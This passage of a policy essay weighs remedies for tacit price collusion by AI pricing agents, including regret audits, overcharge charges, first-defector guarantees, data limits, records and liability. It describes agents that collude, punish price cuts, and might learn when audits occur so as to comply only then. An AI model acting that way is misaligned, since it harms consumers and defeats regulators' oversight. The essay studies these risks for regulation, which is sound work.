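|---|---|---|---|
| **Rounds 1–50** | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| **Rounds 51–100** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

No single action earns more than 0 in total. In an idealised version, a player with no swap regret must choose A throughout the first half, earning 25. It can then play A for at most 25 more rounds, because after that it would have done better to play C every time it played A. It must play B for the remaining 25 or more rounds, so it ends with at least 25. The player earns more than any fixed action would by using information about its surroundings that it got only from its own payoffs. Hartline and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in some games between two learners that adjust gradually.

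A law could not sensibly require pricing agents both to pass a regret audit and to learn nothing useful from their rivals' behaviour. But information can be useful without supporting collusion, and the proof concerns specially constructed games. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that these games may not be representative, but say they still rule out a blanket ban.

Hartline and colleagues direct their argument at laws in California and New York, a federal bill and the RealPage case. The argument fits some of these poorly, because California's law still requires an agreement or coercion, and the RealPage settlement does not restrict the use of public data. They favour closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of data flows that pool competitors' sensitive information, which is roughly what the settlement provides.

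### Charging firms for high prices

Damages that grow with the overcharge can lower the price that is most profitable for a cartel, while a fixed fine may not. Applying such damages to lawful tacit collusion would require new legislation, and they would then be more like a tax on high prices than a punishment. This charge could lower prices whatever made them high, as long as the agent's profit figures include it and the agent is still learning.

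The authority would have to estimate the competitive price, and if its estimate were too low, it would penalize innocent firms. If costs in the two-firm market rose from 1 to 1.10, the competitive price would rise from 1.47 to about 1.56. An authority that missed the change would bill competing firms for an overcharge of 0.09 on every unit.

Idowu and colleagues describe a penalty that does not require this estimate. Chica and colleagues (2024) simulated Q-learning agents setting prices for competing platforms, and penalised any platform that charged more than the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. The rule presumably works by deterring the first price increase. If both firms already charged 1.93, neither would exceed the average or pay a penalty, so the rule looks better at preventing collusion than at ending it. It would also penalise a firm that charged more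 because its product was better.

The timing of penalties may matter as much as their size. Chassang and Ortner cite evidence that frequent, moderate penalties change behaviour more than rare, large ones, and suggest that quick feedback would help artificial decision-makers learn too. They leave open whether this works for firms. Courts might also accept weaker proof for a small penalty, but that would lead to more mistaken penalties.

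### Rewarding the first agent to defect

Ordinary leniency programs do little when firms have no meeting or message to confess. Idowu and colleagues describe a version for pricing agents, proposed by Banerjee (2023), in which a price cut takes the place of a confession. The first agent to cut its price receives a revenue guarantee, which pays out only if its rivals respond by cutting theirs.

Suppose the guarantee tops up profit to 33.7 per period in the two-firm market. An agent that cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.66 immediately earns 41.2. If its rival retaliates by charging 1.47, the guarantee covers the agent's loss. Retaliation therefore no longer deters the price cut, and neither agent can rely on the other to stay at 1.93. Banerjee expects prices to return to the competitive level immediately, without anyone having to pay.

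Rivals also respond to price cuts when they are competing, so a regulator that saw only prices could not tell competition from punishment and might end up subsidising whichever firm cut first. Idowu and colleagues add that agents could take turns colluding and defecting to collect the reward. A smaller guarantee would reduce that incentive, but might no longer offset the retaliation. Agents that price high from habit would not respond unless they noticed the guarantee.

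Idowu and colleagues also suggest paying separate monitoring agents to report suspicious patterns. These agents would not need to be certain, since a report could simply trigger an audit. But a seller's own agent would have an incentive to file false reports about competitors, and checking each report could cost more than the scheme saves.

### Changing the market

A new competitor can lower prices without anyone having to establish why they were high. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile market, where three operators avoided offering low-cost plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. The three then launched budget brands. Governments can subsidise entry or promise in advance to buy from new suppliers. Chassang and Ortner argue from Japanese data that a minimum price in public tenders can weaken a cartel, because its members can no longer deter entrants by threatening a price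 war.

Encouraging new firms to enter a market is expensive, and the results in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* suggest that an entrant that also uses a language model may join the collusion. An authority could favour entrants that set prices by a different method, though mixing models has not reliably lowered prices in experiments.

A cheaper option for an online marketplace is to reward sellers for cutting their prices. Suppose that, in the two-firm market, it shows customers only the firm with the lower price, or both if their prices are equal. A firm that undercuts a price of 1.93 could then earn about 55 in that period, up from 41. But a price war would also become harsher, with prices falling almost to cost. The two effects nearly cancel, so the minimum discount factor for collusion stays at about 0.39.

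The reward for cutting prices first has to last longer than the rival's retaliation. At a discount factor of 0.95, collusion would break down if the marketplace showed only the firm that cut first for at least 19 periods, even after its rival matched the cut. During this protection, customers would pay about 1.80 instead of 1.93 but lose the choice of a second product, which under the demand formula leaves them slightly worse off than under collusion. The policy therefore makes sense only if the threat of being undercut keeps prices low and the marketplace seldom has to use the protection. It also depends on the marketplace wanting lower prices, which is less likely if it earns a percentage of each sale.

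Limits on data can make it harder for rivals to detect a price cut. A platform could delay or aggregate the figures it gives sellers, change their identifiers, or collect sealed bids. The delay must be long compared with the time between price changes, so a one-day delay would do little to hinder collusion among patient agents that reprice daily. Such limits also achieve little where agents can read each other's posted prices. Byrne and colleagues found that restricting only one firm's data softened competition.

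### Deciding what to publish

Transparency can help either buyers or sellers, so a regulator has to choose what to reveal, to whom and when. Publishing prices helped drivers on the Italian motorway, but in the Danish concrete market it probably helped the sellers. An authority may therefore do better to keep data on confidential discounts for its own audits.

The case for allowing public announcements of future prices is even weaker, since customers cannot buy at a price that a firm may never charge. Idowu and colleagues describe how the European Commission made container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding intentions, which they had used to signal planned price increases, but did not fine them.

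Regulators also have to decide how much of their own rules to disclose. *Institutional AI* published its list of violations and sanctions. Certification tests, by contrast, have to stay private, and Idowu and colleagues recommend adding random audits so that agents cannot learn when to comply. A regulator could publish its prohibitions and the size of its penalties while keeping its test markets and audit schedule secret. But with too much secrecy, firms that cannot predict which prices will trigger an investigation may avoid useful price changes.

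### Records and responsibility

Most of these proposals need evidence that only the firm has. A record-keeping duty could cover the agent's prompts, prices, messages and stored notes, the data it saw, and the version of the model that made each decision. Idowu and colleagues also recommend disclosure of system prompts and fine-tuning. *Institutional AI* kept a log that nobody could alter and gave each version of the rules a digital fingerprint. A firm could log and fingerprint its prompts and software in the same way. An investigator could then rebuild the market at a chosen moment and test how the agent responds to a price cut.

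Version records matter because a developer could slightly alter a banned model and release it under a new name. Idowu and colleagues see this as an unsolved problem for penalties aimed at agents. Holding the firm responsible avoids much of the problem, since the firm keeps its identity whichever model it uses.

Idowu and colleagues worry that holding firms liable regardless of what they knew would be unfair to those whose agents learned to collude without instructions. But these firms chose their agents, collect the extra profit, and can switch the agents off. A fairer rule might make liability depend on what the firm knew or should have checked. Chassang and Ortner suggest compulsory outside audits in markets that seem uncompetitive. Once an auditor had warned a firm that its agent kept prices high by threatening retaliation, the firm could no longer claim ignorance. Chassang and Ortner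 also suggest compulsory liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to charge more to cover risky software.

If the audits were voluntary, firms would have an incentive not to commission them. Compulsory records would burden small shops more than large retailers, so a legislator might limit the requirement to concentrated markets or large sellers. Records alone would not prohibit conduct that is now lawful, but they would let an authority find out which remedy a market needs.

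### How the proposals compare

The table assumes that each measure is legally available and that firms comply with it.

| Proposal | When collusion is tacit | When high prices are a habit | When the regulator sees only prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban on agents that punish price cuts** | Works if tests reveal the punishment | Does not work | Does not work; needs the agent or its code |
| **Behavioural certification** | Works if the test resembles the market | Works on the same condition | Does not work; needs the agent |
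| **Regret audit** | Works, but weakly for small overcharges | Works, with the same weakness | Does not work; needs sales and a cost range |
| **Charge based on the overcharge** | Works if large enough | Works if the agent is still learning | Unreliable without costs and demand |
| **Guarantee for the first to cut** | May work | Works only if an agent tries a cut | Can't separate punishment from competition |
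| **Entry** | Works unless the entrant joins in | Works if the entrant undercuts | Works |
| **Marketplace rewards for price cuts** | Work if they outlast retaliation | Work only if an agent tries a cut | Work |
| **Limits on data** | Work if agents can't find the data elsewhere | Do not work | Work |
| **Records and firm liability** | Support other measures | Support other measures | Do not work; need the firm's files |

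Most measures that require only price data change the market. To act on individual agents, an authority needs legal powers to obtain more than price data.

### The case for relying on existing law

Many lawyers would say that none of this is necessary yet, a view that *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* sets out and rejects. They argue that firms have always watched their rivals and followed price leaders, which the law allows, and that penalising software for the same conduct would hold machines to a stricter standard than people. They also argue that courts have adapted to new kinds of economic evidence before, and that authorities can already screen markets, investigate shared vendors and challenge the abuse of a dominant position.

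Antitrust enforcement can mistakenly punish competition. Chassang and Ortner recall a 1967 US Supreme Court case in which national bakeries cut prices in Salt Lake City after a local maker of frozen pies entered the market. The majority ruled against the bakeries, while the dissenting justices objected that antitrust law was now discouraging the price cuts it was meant to protect. A rule against agents that respond strongly to price cuts could repeat that mistake on a much larger scale, because software responds to rivals continually.

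The paper replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it difficult, and that AI agents remove the difficulty. It calls equal treatment "regulatory abdication, not neutrality". This argument would be strong if agents colluded reliably, but the experiments do not establish that they do, and nobody has yet measured the harm from language models in a real market. Requiring certification for every pricing agent would impose a definite cost to prevent a harm of unknown size.

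Existing law is weaker when an authority finds a market with persistently high prices but no agreement. In the United States, regulators can negotiate a consent order, in which a firm accepts restrictions without admitting guilt. But their leverage comes from the threat of a lawsuit, so firms that have broken no law have little reason to settle. Chassang and Ortner also warn that firms under such an order may stop communicating but continue to collude tacitly.

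The UK's market investigations come closest to addressing coordination without an agreement, because they allow remedies without proof of one. An authority with that power could require records from the largest sellers, audit their prices, and run tests on copies of their agents before choosing a remedy. This would leave most firms alone and produce the field evidence that both sides of the argument lack.
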